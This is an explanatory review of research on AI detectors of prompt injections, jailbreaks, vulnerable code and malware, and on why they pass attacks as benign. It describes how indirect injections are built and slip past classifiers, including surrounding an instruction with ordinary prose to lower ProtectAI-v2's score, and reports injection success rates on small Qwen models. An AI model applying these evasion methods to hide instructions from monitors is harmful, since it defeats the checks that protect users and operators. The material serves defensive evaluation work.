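In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas tested three released prompt-injection detectors, all small classifiers rather than chatbots. ProtectAI-v2 comes from the security company Protect AI. The other two are versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each detector gives the probability that an input is an attack.

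Biswas set the thresholds with 399 harmless direct prompts, which stand alone rather than inside a document. Each detector's threshold was the score that only 1% of these prompts exceeded, and Biswas kept it fixed for every other test. Each threshold therefore depends on about four unusual prompts. All three thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 therefore flags an input even when it assigns only a 1% probability of an attack.

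The attacks came from three public collections. The first supplied 263 direct injections and the second 396 jailbreaks. Biswas built 210 indirect injections from the third, Microsoft's BIPIA, by appending an instruction to an email or a table. Sixty of these insert scams or misinformation. The other 150 change what the model does without using harmful words, for example by making it answer in emoji or in another language. The detectors missed the following shares of attacks at the frozen thresholds.

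| Detector | Direct attacks | Jailbreaks | Harmful instructions in documents | Behaviour-changing instructions in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% |

The detectors missed 53% to 84% of the direct attacks, even though these attacks came from the same collection as the prompts used to set the thresholds.

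The detectors did much better on jailbreaks, which Biswas thinks are close to what they were built to catch. Part of the two Prompt-Guard models' success came from flagging prompts too readily. They flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak set instead of the intended 1%, while ProtectAI-v2 stayed near 1%.

The detectors' misses were not predicted by how different the attacks looked from the direct ones. Biswas trained a separate classifier to tell the direct attacks from each of the other sets, and it did so almost perfectly for every set, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well.

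When the detectors missed an attack, they gave it an average attack probability of about 0.01 or less, which means they were about 99% confident or more that it was benign. Much of this apparent certainty comes from the detectors' low thresholds, because an attack is missed only if it scores below the threshold. Even so, the average miss scored at most about half the threshold.

At its frozen threshold, ProtectAI-v2 also flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 31% of the documents with a behaviour-changing instruction, so adding an attack made an alarm less likely. It also flagged 46% of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, compared with 19% and 13% for the Prompt-Guard models. Biswas then reset each threshold so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless documents. At that setting, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99% of the behaviour-changing instructions, the larger Prompt-Guard-2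 missed 96%, and the smaller one missed all of them. The 69% miss rates in the table therefore understate how many of these attacks the detectors miss when false alarms are kept to 1%.

All the documents came from one collection, and they were short. Half of the inputs Biswas measured had 19 tokens or fewer, about the length of a sentence, so the test provides little evidence about long emails or web pages.

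Biswas also used judgement in choosing the attacks. The study dropped BIPIA instructions that a detector could reasonably pass as benign. Biswas gives translating a response as an example, but the study kept language translation as one of its five behaviour-changing categories. The two larger detectors missed more attacks in that category than in any other. Without it, their miss rates would be 64% and 66% instead of 69%, so the result would still hold.

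### Harmful wording and the surrounding document

To find out why the detectors missed these injections, Biswas varied wording and placement separately. Some instructions used harmful wording, and others used harmless wording and only changed the model's behaviour. The detectors scored each instruction alone and inside a document. Their average attack probabilities were as follows.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
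|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction to the model does not belong in a document that someone else wrote, so a detector that recognised injections should give an instruction a higher score when it is embedded in such a document. The score fell in five of the six comparisons and rose only from 0.001 to 0.005 in the sixth.

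Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. This fits the larger Prompt-Guard-2 well. Its scores depend mostly on wording, and it missed 22% of the harmful instructions in documents but 69% of the harmless-sounding ones. The smaller version shows the same pattern more weakly.

ProtectAI-v2 doesn't fit this pattern. When the instructions stood alone, it scored the harmless wording more than twice as high as the harmful wording. Putting the instructions in the document lowered its score.

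Embedding an instruction in other text makes the input longer, so length alone might have lowered the score. Biswas checked this by surrounding the same harmless-sounding instructions with either coherent, harmless text or meaningless padding of equal length. ProtectAI-v2 gave an average score of 0.600 with 600 characters of padding and 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 stayed near zero throughout. Ordinary prose around an attack can therefore hide it from ProtectAI-v2, and length isn't the reason.

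It is unclear how general this effect is. The same detector flagged 40% of the harmless BIPIA documents, so harmless text doesn't always lower its score, and the effect may depend on which documents Biswas used. The averages also don't show how many instructions the detector would miss, since even 0.070 is above ProtectAI-v2's threshold. Biswas calls the experiment exploratory because the idea came after the main results.

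Still, this resembles the case of the Android app that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged benign until Qian and colleagues gave the model only selected extracts. In both cases the attack stayed the same, and changing the harmless material around it changed the result.

### Good ranking, wrong threshold

Biswas repeated the main test with a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to see whether the problem was specific to this type of classifier. Biswas asked the model whether each input contained an injection, used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score, and set and froze the threshold as before. The model missed 31% of the direct attacks, 8% of the jailbreaks, 47% of the harmful instructions in documents and 80.5% of the behaviour-changing ones.

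Qwen's scores separated behaviour-changing instructions from harmless inputs much better than the smaller detectors' scores did, even though that last figure resembles the smaller detectors' failure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On behaviour-changing instructions, Qwen's AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.63 and 0.59 for the Prompt-Guard models and 0.42, worse than chance, for ProtectAI-v2.

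Qwen usually gave a document with an attack a higher score than one without, but both scores tended to fall below a threshold set on direct prompts. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, while Biswas had aimed for 1%, so lowering the threshold would catch more attacks and keep false alarms at an acceptable level. Biswas therefore calls Qwen's result a failure of the threshold and not of discrimination (the ability to tell the two groups apart). No threshold would help ProtectAI-v2, because it scores harmless documents as high as attacks or higher.

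How much a better threshold would recover is another matter, and Biswas published no re-tuned miss rate for Qwen. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones with far more false alarms than anybody would accept. For a rough idea, suppose that the scores of attacks and of harmless inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})\right)$$

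where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an AUROC of 0.909 and 1% false alarms, the detection rate is about 33%. On that assumption, Qwen would still miss about two thirds of the attacks at the intended setting, and 40% if the operator accepted 5% false alarms. The misplaced threshold explains part of the 80.5%, but probably not most of it.

Real scores can be far from the bell curves. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals rather than in the text alone, using four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 12 families of published jailbreaks. On Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family. If the scores had followed bell curves, it would have caught about 63% of that family at a 5% false-alarm rate, but it caught 0.2%. On Llama 2, MTK caught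 11% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just under the threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues also found that a threshold set on curated prompts produces more false alarms than intended on real users' prompts. They aimed for a 5% false alarm rate, but MTK's was between 12% and 27%, depending on the chat model. When they reset the threshold using real prompts, MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 97% to 57%, so the higher figure had depended on the extra false alarms.

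The same study provides some of the more direct evidence that unfamiliarity itself causes misses. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless and malicious examples. When the researchers replaced some of the malicious examples with ones resembling the missed family, detection of that family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. More ordinary malicious examples made no difference. But average detection of the other 11 families dropped from 79% to 73%. On a fourth model, Mistral, the same change made detection worse for the target family and much worse for the rest.

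### Do the missed injections work?

A missed injection matters less if the model behind the detector would not have followed it. Biswas tested this by asking two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the documents containing the 210 injections, with no defence other than the detector. The injections succeeded 41% of the time on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model.

For ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, missed injections succeeded about as often as caught ones (38% to 44% versus 37% to 46%). These two detectors passed between 53% and 68% of the injections that worked, and the small Prompt-Guard-2 passed nearly all of them.

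So the misses aren't just disagreements with a label. But the most reliable successes were getting the models to answer in emoji, which worked every time, and neither model had access to tools or private data. The test shows that hidden instructions can take control of a small, undefended model's output, but not whether they would work on a current assistant or do any damage there.

### Earlier findings on the confidence of guard models

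*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported overconfidence in tests of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. All nine can judge a chatbot's responses. Six, including WildGuard and three generations of Llama Guard, can also judge users' prompts. These models screen for harmful content in general, whereas the detectors in *Confidently Wrong* look for injections.

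Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. On seven sets of prompts, the average error ranged from 14% for WildGuard to 29% for the first Llama Guard. Most verdicts from these two models and from Llama Guard 3 had a confidence above 90%. Three of the nine models were not generally overconfident.

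The measure counts confident misses and confident false alarms alike, but the HarmBench benchmark contains only harmful prompts, so false alarms cannot occur there. The first Llama Guard had an error of 68% on HarmBench, which implies that it confidently passed many harmful prompts as safe. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 9%.

On prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, the calibration errors were between 35% and 69%. Liu and colleagues treat WildGuard's results as a warning about its reliability, because it had an error of 34.9% despite an excellent F1 of 92.8%. WildGuard is an odd example of overconfidence, though. With an F1 that high, at most 13% of its verdicts can be wrong, so wrong verdicts can add at most 13 points to the error. Unless the two figures are inconsistent, the rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. The first Llama Guard's 69% error is better evidence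 of confident misses.

They also tried to correct the model's confidence without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which can pull extreme probabilities towards 50%. Contextual calibration adjusts for the model's bias towards one verdict when the input has no content to judge. This bias can be strong. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, and gave the single word "unsafe" 92%. A third method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled inputs.

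| Average calibration error of six guard models on jailbreak prompts | |
|---|---|
| No correction | 51% |
| Temperature scaling | 49% |
| Contextual calibration | 44% |
| Batch calibration | 54% |

(These averages are calculated from the figures for individual models, because the ones printed in the study don't match them.)

Contextual calibration helped most, but for WildGuard it amounts to lowering the probability threshold for labelling a prompt unsafe from 50% to 0.5%. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, this cut WildGuard's error from 6% to almost zero. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where more than two thirds of the prompts are safe, it raised the error from 34% to 59%, presumably through false alarms.

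None of the three corrections changes which of two prompts gets the higher score, so they can't help ProtectAI-v2 with injections in documents. They can make a confidence figure more accurate or, in effect, move a threshold, which might help a detector like the Qwen judge. Each needs something an operator may lack, such as labelled examples from the right setting or access to the model's raw scores.

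### New prompts and old benchmarks

The evidence above does not establish how much accuracy detectors lose when a prompt is new to their training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

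The two sets aren't directly comparable, because 600 of the public prompts are harmless and only ten of the new ones are. A lenient model would do well on the public set and badly on the new one even if new attacks were no harder to detect. But this difference can't explain the whole drop. Qwen3Guard caught at least 83% of the public attacks, even assuming all its errors on that set were missed attacks, and at most about 36% of the new ones.

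Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data. But the new attacks may just have been harder, since many posed as business or research requests. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the same prompts, so a large drop isn't inevitable. The study has one author and 145 new prompts, so it's plausible but unproven that the models memorised the benchmarks.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a starker contrast, with ProtectAI-v2 scoring an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. *GuardNet* treats this as a sign of memorisation. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, with no injected instruction, and an injection detector that passes them may be working correctly.

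### Jailbreaks over ten months

Attacks with known dates show more clearly how a detector's performance changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector based on Llama 3.2 3B on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

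The data help explain why this decline is modest compared with the malware results. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates that people shared on one website, each combined with a different harmful request. New templates appeared and old ones lost popularity, but many kept circulating, so the detector often received templates it had already processed. The general training of the underlying Llama model may also have included some of the jailbreaks, since Meta released the model in 2024, after all of them had circulated.

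The decline was also gradual, with the detector's lowest daily scores for jailbreaks falling slowly over the months. Piet and colleagues took advantage of this by having the detector retrain itself every week. It labelled the week's prompts, added them to its training data as though the labels were correct, and trained again. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the average miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, as good as retraining with the true labels. But self-training did not help when the detector started with only one week of labelled data instead of a month. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it then missed 2.5% of attacks, slightly more than a detector that never retrained.

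Self-training depends on the detector recognising most new attacks, because any it labels benign enter its training data as examples of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak missing from their dataset. It caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only jailbreaks that got a harmful answer from a chat model.

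They had more success with a method that ignores what an attack looks like. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system replaces the request in it with ten other harmful requests in turn and checks whether a language model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak. This method caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds of attack. It missed 4.1% of the familiar jailbreaks that worked, more than the retrained detector did. It also can't raise an alarm until the model has given a harmful answer.

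## Do language models always err towards "benign"?

Language models don't always err towards "benign". Detectors of malicious prompts produced many false alarms as well as misses, and in several tests of general language models, false alarms are the bigger problem. Some models flag nearly every harmless input and miss almost no malicious ones. The same model can err in opposite directions on different tests, so the direction must depend partly on the test.

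### Safe code that looks dangerous

The largest of these tests, the Deception Benchmark, covers vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in ordinary code that an attacker could exploit. Amazon Web Services released it in September 2026. Vulnerable code isn't malicious, but the task has the same form as malware detection, with flawed code in place of attacks.

AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, of which 9,695 count towards a model's score. The other 5,127 are unscored but mixed in with the rest, and the labels are secret, which makes it harder to tune a system to the answers. Of the scored samples, 6,988 are vulnerable and safe variants that differ by a subtle fix. For example, a program that puts a user's input into a database query may look open to attack even though it handles the input safely. In the remaining 2,707, the code stays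 the same but its surroundings change, for instance when a network rule is added that blocks the attack.

Twelve models judged the samples in a single pass, without tools, under two prompts. The direct prompt called for a verdict. The proof-of-exploit prompt required the model to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*.

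| Model | Direct: false alarms | Direct: misses | Proof: false alarms | Proof: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
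| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

Under the direct prompt, no model missed more than 5.2% of the flaws, but the models flagged between 41.5% and 99% of the safe code. Mistral Large called almost everything vulnerable, so catching every flaw doesn't show that it can tell flawed code from safe code. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol raised more false alarms than GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.8 raised more than Opus 4.7, although Opus 5 did much better than all four.

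The proof-of-exploit prompt cut false alarms by 17 to 74 percentage points and raised misses to between 7% and 44%. Llama 3.3 missed 44% of the flaws, up from 1%. The samples were the same, so the prompt must have caused the shift.

Accuracy rose for all 12 models under the stricter prompt, which might suggest that demanding proof makes them better judges. But on a test set with about equal numbers of safe and flawed samples, accuracy also rises when a model that flags nearly everything starts flagging less. A standard measure of discrimination, $d'$, separates the two effects:

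$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{detection rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

If the scores of flawed and safe samples follow bell curves of equal width, $d'$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Its average, calculated from the table, is 1.30 under the direct prompt and 1.31 under the proof-of-exploit prompt. These averages leave out Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large, because a miss rate of zero makes $d'$ infinite. GPT-5.4 improved from about 1.3 to 1.7, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.9 to 0.5. These estimates are rough, since a few mislabelled samples could considerably change a miss rate of 0.1%. Still, on average the stricter prompt seems to have moved the models' threshold without making them better at telling flawed code from safe code.

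The false-alarm rates don't carry over to everyday code. AWS tested candidate samples on leading models, made them harder, and discarded those that a model got right easily. This filter can't have worked equally on the safe and flawed halves of the benchmark, because the models still recognised nearly all the flawed samples under the direct prompt. The surviving safe samples are code that models wrongly flag as flawed. If a benchmark used flawed code chosen because it looks safe, models might well pass that code as safe.

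All the samples were written for the benchmark, so they can't have been in the models' training data. An input can therefore be new to a model and still get the verdict "vulnerable". The underlying patterns were familiar, though, because training data includes a great deal of text about insecure database queries.

### Harmless programs and harmless domain names

Real programs can also set off false alarms, even when nobody designed them to deceive. Crull (2026) ran 1,082 malicious and 762 harmless Windows programs in a sandbox for *LLM-Based Autonomous Agents for Dynamic Malware Analysis*, a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology. The malware came from MalwareBazaar's daily archives for late May and early June 2026. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, then had to label each program "benign" or "malware" based on a shortened report.

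The model had a recall of 73.01% and a precision of 60.91%. It caught 790 malicious programs, missed 292 and flagged about 507 harmless ones. It could barely tell malicious programs from harmless ones, since it flagged 73% of the former and 67% of the latter. Flagging every file would have given a precision of 58.7%, only about two points lower. Slightly more than half of the model's "benign" verdicts were wrong.

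The shortened reports may have pushed the model towards "malware". A full report ran to millions of lines, and Crull cut it to about 5,500 by keeping mostly the sandbox's warnings about suspicious behaviour, with the most severe first. Although the prompt included a caution that these warnings weren't proof, Qwen often treated common behaviour, such as loading a program library, as a clear sign of concealment. Nobody has repeated the test with a different selection of evidence, so the filter's effect is unknown.

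Qwen did much better on one group of harmless programs, the 149 administration tools in Microsoft's Sysinternals suite. It passed the vast majority as benign, although they behave more like malware than the other harmless programs do. Most of the tools asked for keyboard input, which Qwen took as clear evidence that they were harmless. If the model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its verdicts, one reassuring sign could outweigh several alarming ones. Crull warns that malware might pass because of the same mistake, but didn't test this.

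Larger models also leaned towards false alarms when they judged domain names. Some malware finds its control server by generating thousands of domain names from a formula. The attacker knows the formula too, and needs to register only one of the names. Many of these names look like random characters, while others combine dictionary words. Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán (2025), in *The machines are watching*, gave nine models 25,000 such names and 25,000 names from a list of popular websites. The models, tested in December 2024 and January 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large.

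Under the simplest prompt, the nine models missed 2.6% to 13.6% of the malicious names and flagged 13.2% to 31.9% of the harmless ones. Every model had a higher false-alarm rate than miss rate. The models also stated higher confidence when they called a name malicious than when they called it benign, the opposite of what one would expect from models that confidently label things safe.

The models did worse on real traffic. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues took 50,000 harmless domains from the records of the University of Zaragoza, where legitimate services often use subdomains that look machine-generated. Most models' accuracy on harmless names fell by 11% to 24%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed about the same. The paper gives a figure of 5,500 to 12,000 false alarms for this drop, apparently by multiplying the percentages by 50,000. But the models flagged 13% to 32% of harmless names even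 before the drop, so the real number should be higher.

Every model the researchers tried it on did better with a prompt that described harmless names of this kind than with two prompts that didn't mention them. Since all 50,000 domains were harmless, the comparison can't show whether the description also made the models pass more malicious names. It could have, judging by what happened when AWS changed its prompt.

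### Attacks that the model has to find

In all these tests, the model gets a short input that contains the relevant evidence. Analysts often have to find the evidence first, and models miss much more when they have to do the same.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, inserted backdoors into open-source network programs such as web servers, then compiled the programs. They gave AI agents the compiled files and tools for decompiling them. The agents had to decide whether a file contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, identify the function that held it. The backdoors were often only about a dozen lines of code in a program with hundreds or thousands of functions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, even though the researchers considered the backdoors relatively obvious.

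The models erred in both directions within a single benchmark. They reported nonexistent problems in clean files 28% of the time. Opus 4.6 found a backdoor that ran an attacker's commands, assumed it was the program's normal way of running scripts, and moved on. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly claimed that a clean program would execute commands from one of its settings, and described in detail how.

Quesma's later results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists 33 tasks for 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 49% of the detection tasks with a false-alarm rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 46% with no false alarms, so a model can find a good share of the backdoors without flagging clean files. The 49% can't be turned into a miss rate of 51%, because an agent that recognised a backdoor but named the wrong function also failed. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because only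 some of the 33 tasks use clean files.

GPT-5.2-Codex achieved this at its highest reasoning setting. Without that setting, it solved 9%. GPT-5.4 likewise rose from 2% to 18%. Some failures therefore come from stopping too early. When an agent wrongly reports "no backdoor" after a short search, the error may be due more to how little it examined than to any leaning towards "benign".

The same distinction matters for the *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, which Kumar, Chona and Kozlov of the security company Simbian published in April 2026. The Indian Express reports that they asked 11 models to find the attacks in 75,000 to 135,000 entries from computer security logs. Between 1% and 5% of the entries were malicious, and a model could view only ten at a time. In 859 runs, no model found every threat.

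Claude Opus 4.6 again performed best. On average, it retrieved 159 malicious events and reported 113 of them, but this was only 4% to 5% of all the malicious events. If 113 is that share, an average run contained roughly 2,300 to 2,800 malicious events, and the model never retrieved about 94% of them. It appears to have dismissed the 46 it retrieved but did not report, and these make up only about one in fifty of the events it missed.

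So Opus 4.6 reported 71% of the malicious events it saw. Judging that rate requires knowing how many harmless events it also reported, and The Indian Express doesn't give that figure. Simbian's chief executive, Kumar, told the newspaper that the best model found 44 or 45 things out of 100. That doesn't match the 4% to 5% and may refer to stages of an attack, of which Opus 4.6 covered about half. Simbian works on AI for cyber defence and has a commercial interest in showing that general models aren't enough on their own.

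### What sets the direction of the error

In these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 99.9% of the flaws under AWS's direct prompt, but it solved only half of the backdoor tasks and reported about one in twenty of the malicious log events. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all of the flaws under the direct prompt, yet it passed Panther's credential stealer as benign. A fixed preference for either verdict can't explain these results, but at least four features of the tests might.

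The prompt is the explanation with the best experimental support. AWS changed it while keeping the samples and models the same, and all 12 models moved from false alarms towards misses. Asking whether code is vulnerable may lead a model to look for flaws and treat any suspicious pattern as an answer, while asking for proof makes an alarm harder to justify. But the two prompts differ in difficulty as well as emphasis, because proving that an exploit works takes more than recognising a flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show that wording a question to presuppose a flaw would be enough to have the same effect. A cautious prompt doesn't always prevent false alarms either. Llama 3.3 flagged most of Chawla and Prasad's harmless files even though their prompt made "benign" the default.

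The evidence a model receives can also reverse its verdict, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one Android app and for Haiku on the credential stealer. AWS varied the evidence on a larger scale, using its samples in which only the surroundings determine whether the code is safe. The models did worse on these than on AWS's other samples because they flagged the code and ignored the rule that made it harmless.

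How suspicious an input looks probably matters a great deal, but most of the evidence comes from comparing different studies. Models flagged AWS's safe code and the university's domain names, which looked dangerous, but passed several of Panther's packages, which came with professional documentation. These studies also differ in their models, prompts and tasks, so appearance may not be the cause. AWS's paired samples come closer to an experiment, because the two versions of a program look almost the same but only one has the flaw. Under the direct prompt, most models flagged both, which shows that their verdicts depended more on the dangerous pattern than on the fix. A more direct test would give one general model the same attack in a suspicious-looking and an ordinary-looking form, but none of these studies did so. Biswas did something similar with the wording of prompt injections, but for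 small classifiers and with mixed results.

The balance of the test set affects precision without changing any verdict. Crull calculates that Qwen's precision would have been about 28% with four times as many harmless programs. The thesis also cites a 2025 study by Lang and Schreck, in which six models looked for malware in records of a computer's memory. The models' precision was below 22%, which Lang and Schreck attribute to excessive caution. But their accuracy was above 96%, so most of the low precision must come from the rarity of malicious processes in the data.

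The proportion of malicious inputs might also affect the verdicts themselves when a model judges many inputs at once. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues put up to 125 domain names in each request, and a model given dozens of obviously malicious names may become more likely to flag the rest. None of these studies tested this by varying the proportion.

Language models therefore tend to pass attacks as benign when the attack looks like ordinary software, when it makes up a tiny part of a large input, or when the prompt demands proof before an alarm. The clearest large-scale example is Microsoft's Project Ire, which missed many malicious files but raised few false alarms in a test on hard, recent files. The tendency doesn't hold for inputs full of recognisable warning signs, where the models flagged harmless and harmful inputs alike.

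Unfamiliarity doesn't determine which way a model errs either. AWS's code samples were new to the models, and Crull's malware was uploaded about a year after Qwen3-4B came out, yet the models usually raised an alarm in both tests. A new attack is most likely to pass as benign when it also lacks the signs that the model associates with attacks. This explanation fits all the results here but rests mostly on comparisons between studies.

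## What does a neural network output when an input is unlike its training data?

If a new attack lacks familiar signs, a network could judge it benign for at least two reasons. The network might be too confident about a strange input, or it might extract so little from the input that it gives a default answer, which happens to be "benign". Researchers have documented both behaviours, mostly in image classifiers, and their findings seem at first to conflict. None of their experiments tested a large language model's verdicts on malware or malicious prompts, so applying the findings to those verdicts takes some inference.

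### Certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a common type of classifier close to 100% confident in its prediction. The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

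1. For a given input, each unit is either on (its number passes through) or off (its output is zero). All inputs that switch on the same units get their scores from the same linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own formula. The number of regions is finite because the number of units is.
2. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later. It can change region only a limited number of times, and beyond some point it stays in one region for good.
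3. In that last region, the score of label $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the label's row in $V$. Each score changes at a constant rate, so unless two labels tie exactly, one of them pulls ahead by an ever larger margin.
4. The softmax turns margins between scores into probabilities. As the margin grows without limit, the leading label's probability approaches 1.

With two labels, the probability of "benign" in the last region is

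$$p_{\text{benign}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s\alpha + c)}}$$

where $s$ is how much faster the benign score grows than the malicious one, and $c$ is a constant. If $s$ is 0.5 and $c$ is zero, the probability is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. If $s$ were negative, the network would become just as certain of "malicious". Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant, only makes the certainty grow more slowly.

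Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks behave differently. These networks score an input by its distance from the training examples, and they give all labels nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every example.

To see how much scaling is needed in practice, they multiplied images of random noise until a ReLU network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. Most of the scaled images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. But when they brought the values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about nearly all of the images.

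The theorem doesn't apply to language models, because text fits its assumptions even less well than images do. A package reaches a language model as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, which can't be scaled up as the theorem requires. Language models also contain operations, such as attention, that don't fit the piecewise-linear argument. The theorem still rules out the general assumption that a network's confidence must fall as inputs get further from its training data.

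### Falling back on an average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' predictions drifted towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

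$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of training example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The inputs don't appear in the formula.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In that case, the best constant answer is simply the share of each label in the training data. Suppose that 95% of a detector's training examples are benign, and that it gives "benign" the same probability $p$ every time. Its average loss is

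$$-0.95 \ln p - 0.05 \ln(1-p)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.95$. The loss there is 0.20, compared with 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.24 at $p = 0.99$. A detector that got no information from an attack and fell back on this answer would call the attack benign with 95% confidence.

The same detector would output 0.5 for an unfamiliar input if it were trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious examples. For instance, half of the 200 files Chawla and Prasad used to fine-tune Gemini were malware, so the overall label shares in that set favour neither verdict.

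Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to representations that shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its representation of the input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training adapts the weights to the few directions in which the representations of training inputs vary. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks it. After several layers, the output depends mostly on the biases and little on the input. The researchers calculated the final layers' output for a representation of zero and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved that representations can shrink this way in a simplified class of ReLU networks.

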